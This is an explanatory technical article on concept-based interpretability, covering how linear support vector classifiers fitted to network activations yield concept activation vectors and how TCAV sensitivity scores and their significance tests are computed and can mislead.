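# Explaining neural networks with linear support vector classifiers on their activations

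## Concepts, activations and linear classifiers

Concept-based explanation is an approach to understanding trained neural networks through categories that people already use, such as "striped" or "red". A network that sorts photographs computes long lists of unlabeled numbers from the pixel values. The standard example is a network that correctly labels photographs of zebras. It may rely on the stripes, the outline of a horse-like animal, or the dry grass in the background, since many photographs of zebras contain all of these. A high score on ordinary test photographs doesn't show which of these it uses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to find out from the network's internal numbers. The method uses pictures of striped things to find the direction in which the numbers shift when a picture contains stripes, then tests whether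 the zebra score changes when the numbers shift in that direction. The paper calls this direction a concept activation vector, or CAV.

A widely used alternative is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel of a picture by how strongly the class score responds to a change in that pixel. A heatmap of a zebra photograph might highlight the animal's flank, but it does not show whether the network computes stripes, fur or just a contrast of dark and light from that region. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such maps highlight influential regions without revealing how the network represents the pixels internally. A heatmap also covers only one picture at a time, and users cannot ask about a particular concept.

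Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from heatmaps of influential pixels what a network depends on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom, and varied how often the word matched the picture. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out which ones depended on the caption. Fifty online workers studied heatmaps from two of the networks and rated the importance of picture and caption. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The test shows that a person can study a heatmap and still misjudge what the network depends on, but it covered only two kinds of heatmap and three classes, so it does not settle how useful heatmaps are in general.

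### Activations as points in a space

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer typically forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that a layer produces for one input are that input's activations. In ResNet-50, an image classifier that Alain and Bengio (2016) examined in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a late layer produces a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each, or 100,352 in all. These numbers are the coordinates of a single point in a space of 100,352 dimensions. Distances, angles and flat boundaries work there much as they do in three dimensions.

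Choosing a layer splits the network into two parts. The first part, *g*, maps an input *x* to its activations, *a* = *g*(*x*). The second part, *h*, maps the activations to one score per class, so the whole network is *f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)). The split determines where the analyst measures the activations and does not change the network. The analyst can choose any layer, and the results may differ between layers.

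### A concept as two sets of examples

The analyst defines "striped" by example, since neither *g* nor *h* comes with a definition. This takes a concept set of pictures that show stripes and a negative set of pictures to compare them with, often random photographs. The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and the concept need not be one of its classes. For one experiment, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept through an image search engine. Defining a concept this way is convenient but slightly risky, because the examples are the whole definition. If every striped picture happens to show clothing, the set defines striped clothing. The negative set also affects the definition. Random photographs make the concept "striped rather than anything else", while dotted and meshed textures, which Kim and colleagues also used, narrow it to "striped rather than otherwise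 patterned".

Running both sets through *g* gives two clouds of points, and a linear classifier is trained to separate them with a flat boundary. The classifier has one weight for each activation, collected in a weight vector *w*, and a constant *b*. For each picture it computes *w* · *a* + *b* and labels the picture striped if the result is positive. The dot product *w* · *a* multiplies each weight by the matching activation and adds the results. For a vector of length one, it measures how far a point lies along the vector's direction. For example, in a toy layer with three activations, the vector *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) has length one. A picture with activations (3, 1, 2) lies at 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6 along *v*. A picture with activations (1, 0, 5) lies at only 0.6, although its point is farther from the origin.

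The boundary is where *w* · *a* + *b* equals zero. The weight vector *w* is perpendicular to it, so moving along *w* is the shortest way from the plain side to the striped side. Kim and colleagues scaled *w* to length one and used it as the CAV. Any linear classifier yields such a vector. *Probing the Probes* (2025) names two common choices, logistic regression and the linear support vector classifier (linear SVC), which is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets. The mean-difference direction is simpler and needs no classifier. It is the average activation of the concept set minus that of the negative set.

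The gradient of a class score connects the direction *v* with the network's output. It lists the rates at which the score changes as each activation rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Suppose that for the picture at (3, 1, 2) the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1, 0.5). Raising the first activation by 0.01 then raises the score by about 0.02. The concept sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes when the activations move along *v*. It equals the dot product of the gradient with *v*, here 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. If *v* is the CAV for "striped", this positive value means that moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises this picture's zebra score. Because *h* is generally not linear, another zebra picture may have a different gradient and even a negative sensitivity. Kim and colleagues therefore summarise a class by its TCAV score, the share of its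 pictures with positive sensitivity.

### Why a direction

The procedure assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that the activations of striped pictures differ from those of plain ones by roughly the same shift whatever else the pictures contain. Researchers call the general form of this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues define it to mean that adding a multiple of the direction to the activations changes the network's behaviour correspondingly, and that the dot product of the activations with the direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the hypothesis holds. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Concept Activation Regions* that the network never receives concept labels, so there is no reason to expect a flat boundary between the activations of striped and plain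 pictures.

Some early support for linear representations came from language models, which turn each word into a vector. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives approximately the vector for "queen", as if a single direction stood for gender. This arithmetic is less reliable than its fame suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

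In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the pictures that produced the highest values of a single activation in an image network and found that they shared visible properties, such as a rounded stroke in a handwritten digit. They did the same for random directions in the activation space, and those pictures had as much in common. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than its individual coordinates. This is a good reason to stop inspecting activations one by one. It supports the linear assumption less than it may seem to, because if even random directions look meaningful to people, looking meaningful is weak evidence that a direction represents a concept.

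*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) later added an argument based on how networks compute. Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of weighted sums. If a concept lies along a direction, a single unit in the next layer can pick it out in one step, whereas a concept stored in a curved arrangement would take several layers to extract. Training therefore plausibly favours directions. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but it holds vastly more that are nearly so, and a network can use these to represent more than *n* concepts. The concepts then interfere with one another, because a reading along one direction picks up faint traces of others. This argument supports only a tendency, and researchers have since found exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

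### From probes to concept vectors

Researchers were fitting simple classifiers to networks' internal representations before the term "concept vector" came into use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues predicted grammatical and other properties of words from word vectors. In 2016, Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks and called their classifiers probes. They compared the probes, which do not affect the network, to thermometers that take readings at many places at once.

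Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the network's own classes. On ResNet-50, their error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer probed. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so it cannot add information about the picture, but it can put that information in a form the probes can use more easily. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw computer code for it. The code contains more information, but only the photograph is useful to a person who needs to recognize the lion.

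Kim and colleagues, in a 2017 preprint published in 2018, kept the linear classifier but changed its purpose. The user chose the labels, and the main product was the weight vector rather than the accuracy. Applied to the image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3, the method identified stripes as important for the zebra class and red for fire engines. Accuracy still served as a rough guide to where in the network a concept becomes available. Classifiers for colours did well at every layer, while those for objects and people improved in the deeper layers.

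### Readable and used

If a classifier separates striped from plain pictures, including pictures it was not fitted on, the concept is readable from the activations, but the network may not use it. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, one that rises with stripes and one that rises with the length of the mane, and the zebra score is five times the second. A linear classifier can read stripes perfectly from the first activation, yet removing the stripes from the picture would not change the zebra score. The gradient of the score is (0, 5), the direction for stripes is (1, 0), and their dot product is zero. Lee and colleagues draw the same distinction between the formation of a representation, from input to activations, and its use, from activations to output. In the notation above, "readable" describes *g* and "used" describes *h*.

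In real networks too, probes can read information from the activations that the network may not use. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the pictures through untrained layers with random weights cut the error of their probes from 8% to 2%. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read it from the activations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Removing a property that probes read accurately did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much. However, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust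 a language model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. This probe had apparently found something that the model used.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for distinguishing black from white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, reached 99%. The state of the board was linearly readable, but the less successful probes labeled pieces by color instead of by player.

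Concept sensitivity is meant to show whether the network uses a concept, beyond whether the concept can be read from its activations, because the calculation includes *h*. Specialists disagree about how well it does this. Barez and colleagues place CAVs among the methods that in general give no causal evidence about a concept's role in the computation. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that probes by themselves should be used only to generate hypotheses, but they count measuring the effect of concept vectors on predictions among the ways to make probes more informative about causes. Much of the disagreement can be resolved by separating the claim about the vector's effect from the claim about its meaning. The sensitivity measures how *h* responds to a small movement along a particular vector. The evidence that the vector represents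 stripes, rather than something that tends to accompany them in the example pictures, comes entirely from the classifier, which the analyst fitted without using *h*.

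## Fitting a linear support vector classifier to activations

To get a concept vector from a linear SVC, the analyst has to decide how many pictures to use, how to turn a layer's activations into one list of numbers per picture, whether to rescale them, and how to fit and check the classifier. These choices affect the vector, and some also affect whether the accuracy is meaningful.

### From pictures to labelled points

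Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in one experiment. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number for three image networks and recommend at least 60, with as many negatives. This is only a rough guide for SVCs, because their faster method uses average activations instead of a fitted classifier. They took their concepts from Broden, a public collection with 120 pictures for each of 48 patterns, such as "striped" and "polka-dotted".

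Random negatives are very easy to collect in large numbers, but *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that accuracy becomes misleading when one class far outnumbers the other. With 60 striped pictures and 600 random ones, a classifier that never predicts "striped" is right 91% of the time.

The classifier needs one list of numbers per picture, but a layer of an image network usually produces a grid. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into one long list. For the last block of ResNet-50, the classifier then has 100,352 weights, one for each activation, so it can weigh stripes in the top left corner differently from stripes in the centre. The alternative is to pool the activations by averaging over the 7 by 7 positions, which leaves only 2,048 numbers. Pooling amounts to giving every position the same weight, and it also changes which accompanying features the classifier can use.

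An activation with a large numerical range has more influence on the boundary than one with a small range, regardless of how either relates to the concept. Suppose the data consist of one concept point at (2, 1) and one negative point at (0, 0). The widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the line between them, so the weight vector points along (2, 1). If the analyst multiplies the second activation by ten before fitting, the concept point moves to (2, 10) and the weight vector points along (2, 10). Converted back to the original units, the weights point along (2, 100), so the first activation has little effect on the boundary.

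A common remedy is to divide each activation by its standard deviation over the pictures. The analyst must then divide each fitted weight by the same standard deviation, because the gradient of the class score is taken with respect to the unscaled activations. The default classifier in Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, does not rescale the activations. *E-TCAV* (2026) avoids SVCs partly because they are sensitive to feature scaling, and instead uses a vector built from covariances, which it describes as invariant to that scaling.

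### Margin, hinge loss and C

Give each striped picture the label *y* = +1 and each negative the label *y* = −1. The classifier labels a picture correctly when *y* times its score, *w* · *a* + *b*, is positive. A linear SVC asks for more than that. It aims for a value of at least 1, and charges a hinge loss for any shortfall:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − *y*(*w* · *a* + *b*))

A striped picture with a score of 1.7 has a loss of 0. One with a score of 0.4 is on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it, so its loss is 0.6. One with a score of −0.5 is on the wrong side, and its loss is 1.5.

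The points with scores between −1 and +1 form a strip around the boundary, called the margin. Its width is 2/‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector, so short weight vectors mean wide margins. The full objective balances width against losses. In the form that Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, write out, fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to minimise

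½‖*w*‖² + *C* × (sum of the hinge losses of all training pictures)

The analyst sets the positive number *C*, the weight given to the loss when fitting the classifier. A large *C* favors avoiding errors, even if the margin becomes narrow, while a small *C* allows points inside the margin, or on the wrong side, if that makes the margin wider.

In a toy layer with two activations, the concept points are (2, 0) and (3, 2), and the negatives are (0, 0) and (−1, 1). The closest points from opposite groups, (2, 0) and (0, 0), are 2 apart, so a margin separating the groups can be at most 2 wide. The weights *w* = (1, 0) and bias *b* = −1 achieve this width. The boundary is the line where the first activation equals 1. The four points score 1, 2, −1 and −2, so all hinge losses are zero.

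Only (2, 0) and (0, 0) lie on the edges of the margin, so they are the support vectors, the points that determine the boundary. Moving (3, 2) to (5, 4) does not change the boundary. Removing (2, 0) leaves (3, 2) as the only concept point, and the weight vector turns by 34 degrees to point along (3, 2). In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge dissertation on making concept vectors more reliable, Martin (2019) demonstrated the same sensitivity to one point on artificial data by deleting the most influential point.

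The weight vector is always a weighted sum of the training points:

*w* = α₁*y*₁*a*₁ + α₂*y*₂*a*₂ + …

Each multiplier α lies between 0 and *C*, and the support vectors are the points whose α is not zero. In the example, α is 0.5 for (2, 0) and (0, 0), and zero for the other two points. Any *C* of 0.5 or more therefore gives the same boundary. If *C* is lowered to 0.05, all four multipliers equal *C*, and *w* becomes 0.05 × [(2, 0) + (3, 2) − (0, 0) − (−1, 1)] = (0.3, 0.05). The margin widens from 2 to about 6.6 and contains every point. The vector also turns by about 9 degrees and becomes parallel to the mean-difference direction. So *C* affects the direction of the concept vector as well as the number of errors, which is a reason to report it.

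Scaling *w* to length one, the last step, discards the width of the margin and keeps only the direction.

### Solvers and their cost

Several algorithms minimise this objective. Sequential minimal optimisation (SMO) works on the multipliers, one per picture. It adjusts them two at a time, because the multipliers of the concept examples must add up to the same total as those of the negatives. It uses the activations only in dot products between pictures' activation vectors, which suits problems with few pictures and many activations. LIBLINEAR, a library for large linear classifiers, can solve for the weights directly. Both approach the exact optimum.

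Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) goes through the pictures one by one. If a picture's hinge loss is above zero, SGD moves *w* slightly towards the picture's activations for a positive example, or away from them for a negative one. It also shrinks *w* a little with every picture to keep the margin wide. *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, stresses that SGD is a way of training a model, not a kind of model. SGD fits a linear SVC with the hinge loss and a logistic regression with the logistic loss.

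Software for SGD usually replaces *C* with a penalty λ on the squared weights and averages the losses instead of adding them. With *m* training pictures, *C* equals 1/(λ*m*). Captum sets λ to 0.01, which corresponds to a *C* of 1.25 for 80 training pictures. The default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.SGDClassifier* is 0.0001, which corresponds to a *C* of 125 for the same 80 pictures. Two analysts who both report "a linear SVC with default settings" may therefore have used values of *C* that differ by a factor of 100.

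Papers also disagree about which classifier the original method used. Kim and colleagues write only "linear classifier". *E-TCAV* describes it as a linear support vector machine, another name for a linear SVC. Wenkmann and Garreau call logistic regression the default in one passage and SGD with hinge loss the default in another. The second description is very probably right. Martin, who modified the original code for the dissertation, reports that it contained a support vector machine trained by SGD, with logistic regression as an alternative. Captum's version uses scikit-learn's SGD classifier with its default loss, hinge. Xplique, a similar library from deel-ai, also defaults to SGD with hinge loss, and its documentation says the exact solver takes longer.

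According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, the number of operations for an exact fit grows as the larger of two numbers, the number of pictures and the number of activations per picture, times the square of the smaller. For 120 pictures with 100,352 activations each, that is roughly 1.4 billion operations. One pass of SGD over the same data takes about 12 million, so SGD takes less computation as long as it needs far fewer than 120 passes. Averaging the activations takes a single pass. FastCAV uses such averages to compute a vector from the mean activations of all pictures, concept and negative together, to the mean activations of the concept pictures. When the concept and negative sets are equally large, this vector points in the mean-difference direction.

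Schmalwasser and colleagues found that SGD was the fastest of the three SVC solvers for their purposes, and they compared its speed with that of their own method on CPUs. The two methods' average times per vector for ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Measurement | Linear SVC by SGD | FastCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five layers | 135.4 s | 1.1 s |
| Last block only (100,352 activations) | 13.8 s | 0.3 s |
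| Smaller rerun with 30 vectors per concept | 2.9 s | 0.016 s |

The first row gives a ratio of about 120. The paper's headline speed-up of at most 63.6 times fits the timings for the last layers better. The SVC times for the same network differ by a factor of almost 50 between the first row and the rerun, so the absolute figures depend heavily on the set-up. In the rerun, logistic regression took 8.4 seconds, longer than the SVC.

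Kim and colleagues typically fitted 500 classifiers per concept, each against different random pictures, to check that the result was stable. At 135 seconds per classifier, this takes almost 19 hours for one concept at one layer.

SGD visits the pictures in random order and usually stops before it reaches the exact optimum. Martin found that changing only the random seed gave surprisingly different vectors for the same data. An exact SVC solver gives the same vector every time, and Martin, who trained on about 34 pictures per concept, did not find it too slow in practice. SGD was designed for data sets with very many examples, but concept sets are small. An analyst fitting an SVC to a few dozen pictures therefore has little reason to accept the extra randomness, unless they need so many fits that speed matters.

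### Why training accuracy is uninformative

If three points in a plane do not all lie on one line, a straight line can separate them by label however two labels are assigned. No straight line can do this for four points at the corners of a square when one pair of opposite corners has one label and the other pair has the other. In a space of *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to *d* + 1 points under any assignment of two labels, provided that the points are in general position, the higher-dimensional counterpart of not lying on one line.

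Concept sets fall far below this limit. For 60 striped and 60 random pictures at the last block of ResNet-50, requiring every picture's score to equal its label gives 120 equations of the form *w* · *a* + *b* = *y*, with 100,352 weights and one constant as unknowns. If the points are in general position, these equations have a solution for each of the 2¹²⁰ (more than 10³⁶) ways to assign the labels. One assignment marks the striped pictures, while others mark the pictures with file names in the first half of the alphabet or those for which a coin came up heads. A linear SVC with a high enough *C* separates the training pictures perfectly in all these cases, so 100% training accuracy is no evidence that the layer represents stripes. Pooling down to 2,048 activations does not help, since 2,048 is still far more than 120.

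In two dimensions, the support vectors are usually a few points near the boundary, but with so many dimensions, nearly every point can be a support vector on the edge of the margin. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted SVCs for 40 concepts, using this layer's activations for 50 concept pictures and 50 random ones, and found that 77% of the concept pictures and 98% of the random ones were support vectors. They suspect that the figure is lower for concept pictures because their activations lie closer together.

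The remedy is to test the classifier on pictures it was not fitted to. A boundary fitted to labels from a coin toss will be right about half the time on new pictures, while one fitted to stripes should do better. Kim and colleagues used a held-out set one third the size of the training set. Captum sets aside a third of all pictures, and Xplique a fifth.

As a control, Martin trained classifiers on Inception v3 activations to separate one set of random pictures from another. On held-out pictures they did no better than chance at any layer, as expected, because both sets came from the same source. The control is easy to run and would expose mistakes such as the same picture appearing in both the training and held-out sets.

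Held-out accuracy is still a coarse measure when the sets are small. Holding out a third of 120 pictures gives a test set of 40, so each test picture accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. If the true accuracy is 90%, the standard error is almost 5 points, and a difference between 88% at one layer and 93% at the next could easily be due to chance. Averaging over repeated splits helps somewhat, but the concept set still contains only 60 different pictures.

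### Accuracy across layers and over training

Researchers use held-out accuracy to track where in a network, and when during training, a concept becomes readable. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy was high throughout the network for colours and rose in later layers for objects. They treat these accuracies as a lower bound on how well a layer represents a concept, because a linear classifier may miss a concept that the layer represents in another form.

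Martin repeated the exercise on Inception v3 with four colours, four textures and four kinds of scene, using 50 pictures for each and training five classifiers per concept and layer. Accuracy for textures was very high by the middle of the network and stayed there. Accuracy for scenes, such as roads, started much lower and improved gradually. Both results fit the usual account, in which early layers respond to edges and simple patterns and later layers combine them. Accuracy for colours rarely exceeded 90%, which Martin attributes to the random pictures used as negative examples, many of which also contain something green or red. If so, a better network would not have raised the accuracy.

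To follow textures through training, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 90 passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. After each pass, they computed vectors at the end of each of the network's four blocks, comparing each texture with 100 sets of random pictures, for a total of 36,000 vectors per texture. Based on the timings for the last block, SVCs would have taken almost six days per texture and FastCAV about three hours, so they used FastCAV. Their accuracy curves are therefore for mean-based classifiers, not SVCs.

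Classifier accuracy rose during training and jumped sharply after each cut of the learning rate to a tenth, as did the network's accuracy on its own task. The ranking of textures changed with depth. "Wave" was the most readable texture in the first block, second in the next, and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that the early and middle layers are more likely to learn textures than the later ones.

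Their other measurements make this conclusion look less general. The same kind of classifier, also fitted to patterns from Broden, reached 98% at the last block of the pretrained ResNet-50 in their timing experiment, against an average of 89% over five layers. In that network, textures were more readable at the end than elsewhere. The two networks share a design but not necessarily a training recipe, so a curve of accuracy by layer may describe one trained network rather than a type of network. The layers also differ in size, with 802,816 activations from the first block of ResNet-50 and 100,352 from the last. Fitting a classifier with eight times as many weights is a different task, even if both layers represent the concept equally well.

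*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) makes the most extensive use of such curves. It studies a network that DeepMind trained by having it play chess against itself, without examples of human play. Many chess concepts are quantities, so McGrath and colleagues fitted linear probes that predict a number instead of separating two sets, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. The concepts ranged from specific patterns on the board to components of the evaluation function of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Their "what–when–where" plots show how well each concept can be predicted at every layer and at successive points in training.

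Many human concepts became predictable as training went on. In the trained network, accuracy for many of them increased from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes them in stages. The 2021 preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* also reports that a small fraction of each layer's activations was enough for accurate predictions. The improvement with depth and training is stronger evidence than a single high accuracy would be, because a probe that merely exploited the large number of activations would not be expected to improve steadily with both.

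The probes failed for some concepts, many of which involve pawns. The preprint suggests that this is a fault of the method, since there are more pawns than other pieces and a pawn concept may therefore need more nonzero weights, which the penalty discourages. For other concepts, accuracy was high everywhere, either because the quantity hardly varies between positions or because a linear probe can already predict it from the network's raw board input. In the second case, the high accuracy isn't due to anything the network learned, which can only be detected by comparison with a probe on the raw input.

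## Measuring how sensitive a prediction is to a concept

Kim and colleagues tested whether a class score responds to a concept by calculating how the score changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV. Held-out accuracy shows only whether the concept can be read from a layer's activations.

### From a small step to a dot product

Let *x* be a picture with activations *a* = *g*(*x*), and let *h*ₖ(*a*) be the score that the later layers compute for class *k*. Moving the activations a distance ε along the CAV *v* changes this score to *h*ₖ(*a* + ε*v*). The change divided by ε is a rate, and the concept sensitivity is the value that this rate approaches as ε shrinks to zero:

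*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*ₖ(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*ₖ(*a*)] / ε = ∇*h*ₖ(*a*) · *v*

The limit is called a directional derivative. It equals a dot product because the step changes the first activation by ε*v*₁, the second by ε*v*₂, and so on. When the step is very small, each change affects the score by its own size times the matching entry of the gradient ∇*h*ₖ(*a*). Adding the effects and dividing by ε gives the dot product. In practice, the analyst computes the whole gradient with one backward pass, a calculation that training already requires, instead of taking steps. The analyst can then reuse the gradient for every concept at that layer.

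The gradient points in the direction that raises the class score fastest. *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter by Li, explains the sign of the sensitivity by the angle between the gradient and the CAV. The sensitivity is positive if the angle is below 90 degrees and negative if it is above. In a layer with 100,352 activations, the angle between two random directions typically differs from 90 degrees by only about a fifth of a degree, so a very small difference can decide the sign.

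Kim and colleagues use the class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. A positive sensitivity therefore does not guarantee that the class becomes more likely. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score by 0.4 and the tiger score by 0.9, zebra becomes less likely relative to tiger.

A derivative also describes only the effect of small steps. Suppose a class score equals max(0, *t* − 1), where *t* is the position along the CAV, and a picture lies at *t* = 0. The score's sensitivity there is zero, but a step of length 3 raises the score by 2. The difference between a plain horse and a striped one may well be a large step like this.

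Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replaced TCAV's derivative with a step of fixed length and recorded the change in the class probability. To compare the two measures, they trained a network on images of lymph node tissue in which the cancerous samples had higher contrast. They then altered the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how much the prediction changed. At one early layer, the fixed step identified which of two images had the larger change 92% of the time, while the derivative did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. At three deeper layers, the derivative was correct 68 to 70% of the time.

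Pfau and colleagues' results for other step lengths cast doubt on their conclusion that the derivative fails even for small changes. At the same early layer, steps of 0.1, 1 and 10 changed the probability by 0.00002, 0.0002 and 0.002 on average, in proportion to their length, and the shortest step still ordered 81% of the pairs correctly. Only a step of 100 had a disproportionate effect. The network was therefore close to linear over most of this range, and a derivative should have worked. The failure may be due to another difference between the measures. Pfau and colleagues describe TCAV's measure as a cosine similarity, which would discard the length of the gradient and with it much of the difference between images.

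### Counting signs across a class

The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures whose sensitivity is positive. For example, take a layer with two activations, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) for "striped" and five zebra pictures:

| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | Dot product with the CAV | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
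| 3 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.3 − 0.4 | −0.7 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. The average sensitivity is 0.14. Wenkmann and Garreau read a score near 1 as a consistent push towards the class, a score near 0 as a consistent push away from it, and a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect. But a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive", so, as *α-TCAV* points out, a concept with no effect on any picture gets a score of 0 rather than 0.5.

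Counting signs ignores the size of the effect. If the fifth sensitivity were −7 instead of −0.7, the average would drop to −1.12, but the TCAV score would still be 0.6. If the second rose from −0.2 to 0.01, the average would only rise from 0.14 to 0.18, but the score would rise to 0.8. Pictures with sensitivities near zero can therefore make the score unstable from one fit to the next. *α-TCAV* addresses this with a smooth count.

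Counting signs does at least give a common scale for comparing layers or networks, while the raw sizes of sensitivities are hard to compare. Suppose someone multiplies all activations in a layer by ten and divides the next layer's weights by ten. The network's outputs and the signs of the sensitivities stay the same, but every gradient at that layer becomes ten times smaller, and so does the average sensitivity.

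Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the software library, reports both measures for the concept "striped" in GoogLeNet, using 50 zebra photographs. Unlike the original method, it averages the gradient over several points between a baseline input and each photograph. It also fits the CAV twice, each time against a different set of 120 random pictures.

| Layer | Share positive, first random set | Magnitude, first random set | Share positive, second random set | Magnitude, second random set |
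|---|---|---|---|---|
| inception4c | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 1.97 |
| inception4d | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| inception4e | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

At the middle layer, using the second random set halved the magnitude but left the share at 1. When nearly all the signs agree, the TCAV score can't be used to tell a strong effect from one half as large.

This kind of agreement is unavoidable close to the output. If the remaining layers only form weighted sums, the gradient is the same for every picture, so all the sensitivities are equal and the score is either 0 or 1. Pfau and colleagues found that scores moved farther from neutral as layers got closer to the output. An extreme score at a late layer is therefore weaker evidence of a strong effect than the same score at an earlier layer.

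Janik and Sankaran (2022) met the same problem when they searched a small network for important directions in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*. For some directions, every sensitivity in a class was positive, so comparing signs was useless. They switched to the standard deviation of the sensitivities. This takes size into account, but it measures how much the effect varies between pictures, so a direction that raised every picture's score at the same rate would get a value of zero.

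### The significance test

A classifier fitted to two sets of random pictures also produces a weight vector, and that vector has a TCAV score like any other. To filter out such meaningless results, Kim and colleagues ran a two-sided t-test of the scores from their repeated fits, typically 500, against 0.5. For *n* scores with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the test computes

*t* = (*m* − 0.5) / (*s*/√*n*)

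A concept passes if *t* is far enough from zero in either direction, so it can also pass by consistently lowering the class score. Finally, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They divided by two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

A concept can pass the test even if its effect is small. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.15. With 500 fits, *t* is about 3 and the p-value is about 0.003, so the concept passes, but with ten fits *t* is about 0.4 and it fails. The analyst chooses the number of fits, and with enough of them almost any departure from 0.5 becomes significant.

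A more serious problem is that all the fits share one concept set. Suppose this set is just 50 random pictures, and the analyst computes mean-difference directions against 50 new negatives each time. Every direction then contains the same concept average, including its accidental features. Two such directions are typically about 60 degrees apart, whereas unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The scores will therefore tend to deviate in the same direction across fits, even though the "concept" is meaningless. The t-test assumes that the 500 scores are independent, but they all depend on the same random choice of concept pictures.

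Pfau and colleagues checked for false alarms by testing concepts on classes that seemed unrelated to them, such as textures for great white sharks and colours for aprons. The original test found a significant effect at every layer they tried, even after correction for multiple tests. They propose instead a permutation test that shuffles the pictures' labels and refits the vector 500 times, which gives a range of scores for meaningless vectors. The p-value is the share of these scores that lie at least as far from neutral as the real score. With their fixed-step measure, this test found 13% of the shark results significant before correction and none after it. With TCAV's own measure, it still found 60% significant before correction, so the choice of test was only part of the problem. The network may use colour when it classifies aprons, but a test that finds every concept significant cannot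 screen out irrelevant ones.

Later descriptions of the method drop the fixed value of 0.5. Li recommends using at least ten random sets and comparing the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which are trained with a random set in place of the concept set. This baseline is better, but the comparison still treats fits with the same concept set as independent. Captum's tutorial seems to make a similar comparison, but it takes the "random" scores from the same classifiers as the striped ones. With only two sets to separate, the vector for the random set is the striped vector reversed, so a striped score of 0.98 comes with a random score of 0.02, and the test in effect still compares the striped scores with 0.5.

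Testing many concepts creates further false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, an analyst who tests 20 irrelevant concepts should expect one to pass. Li therefore uses a Bonferroni correction that divides the threshold by the number of concepts, which would give 0.0025 here. Janik and Sankaran, who screened hundreds of directions, discuss the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the concepts that pass. It sorts the *J* p-values and compares the *j*th smallest with 0.05 × *j*/*J*. For p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the first three pass, while Bonferroni would accept only the first.

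### The first applications

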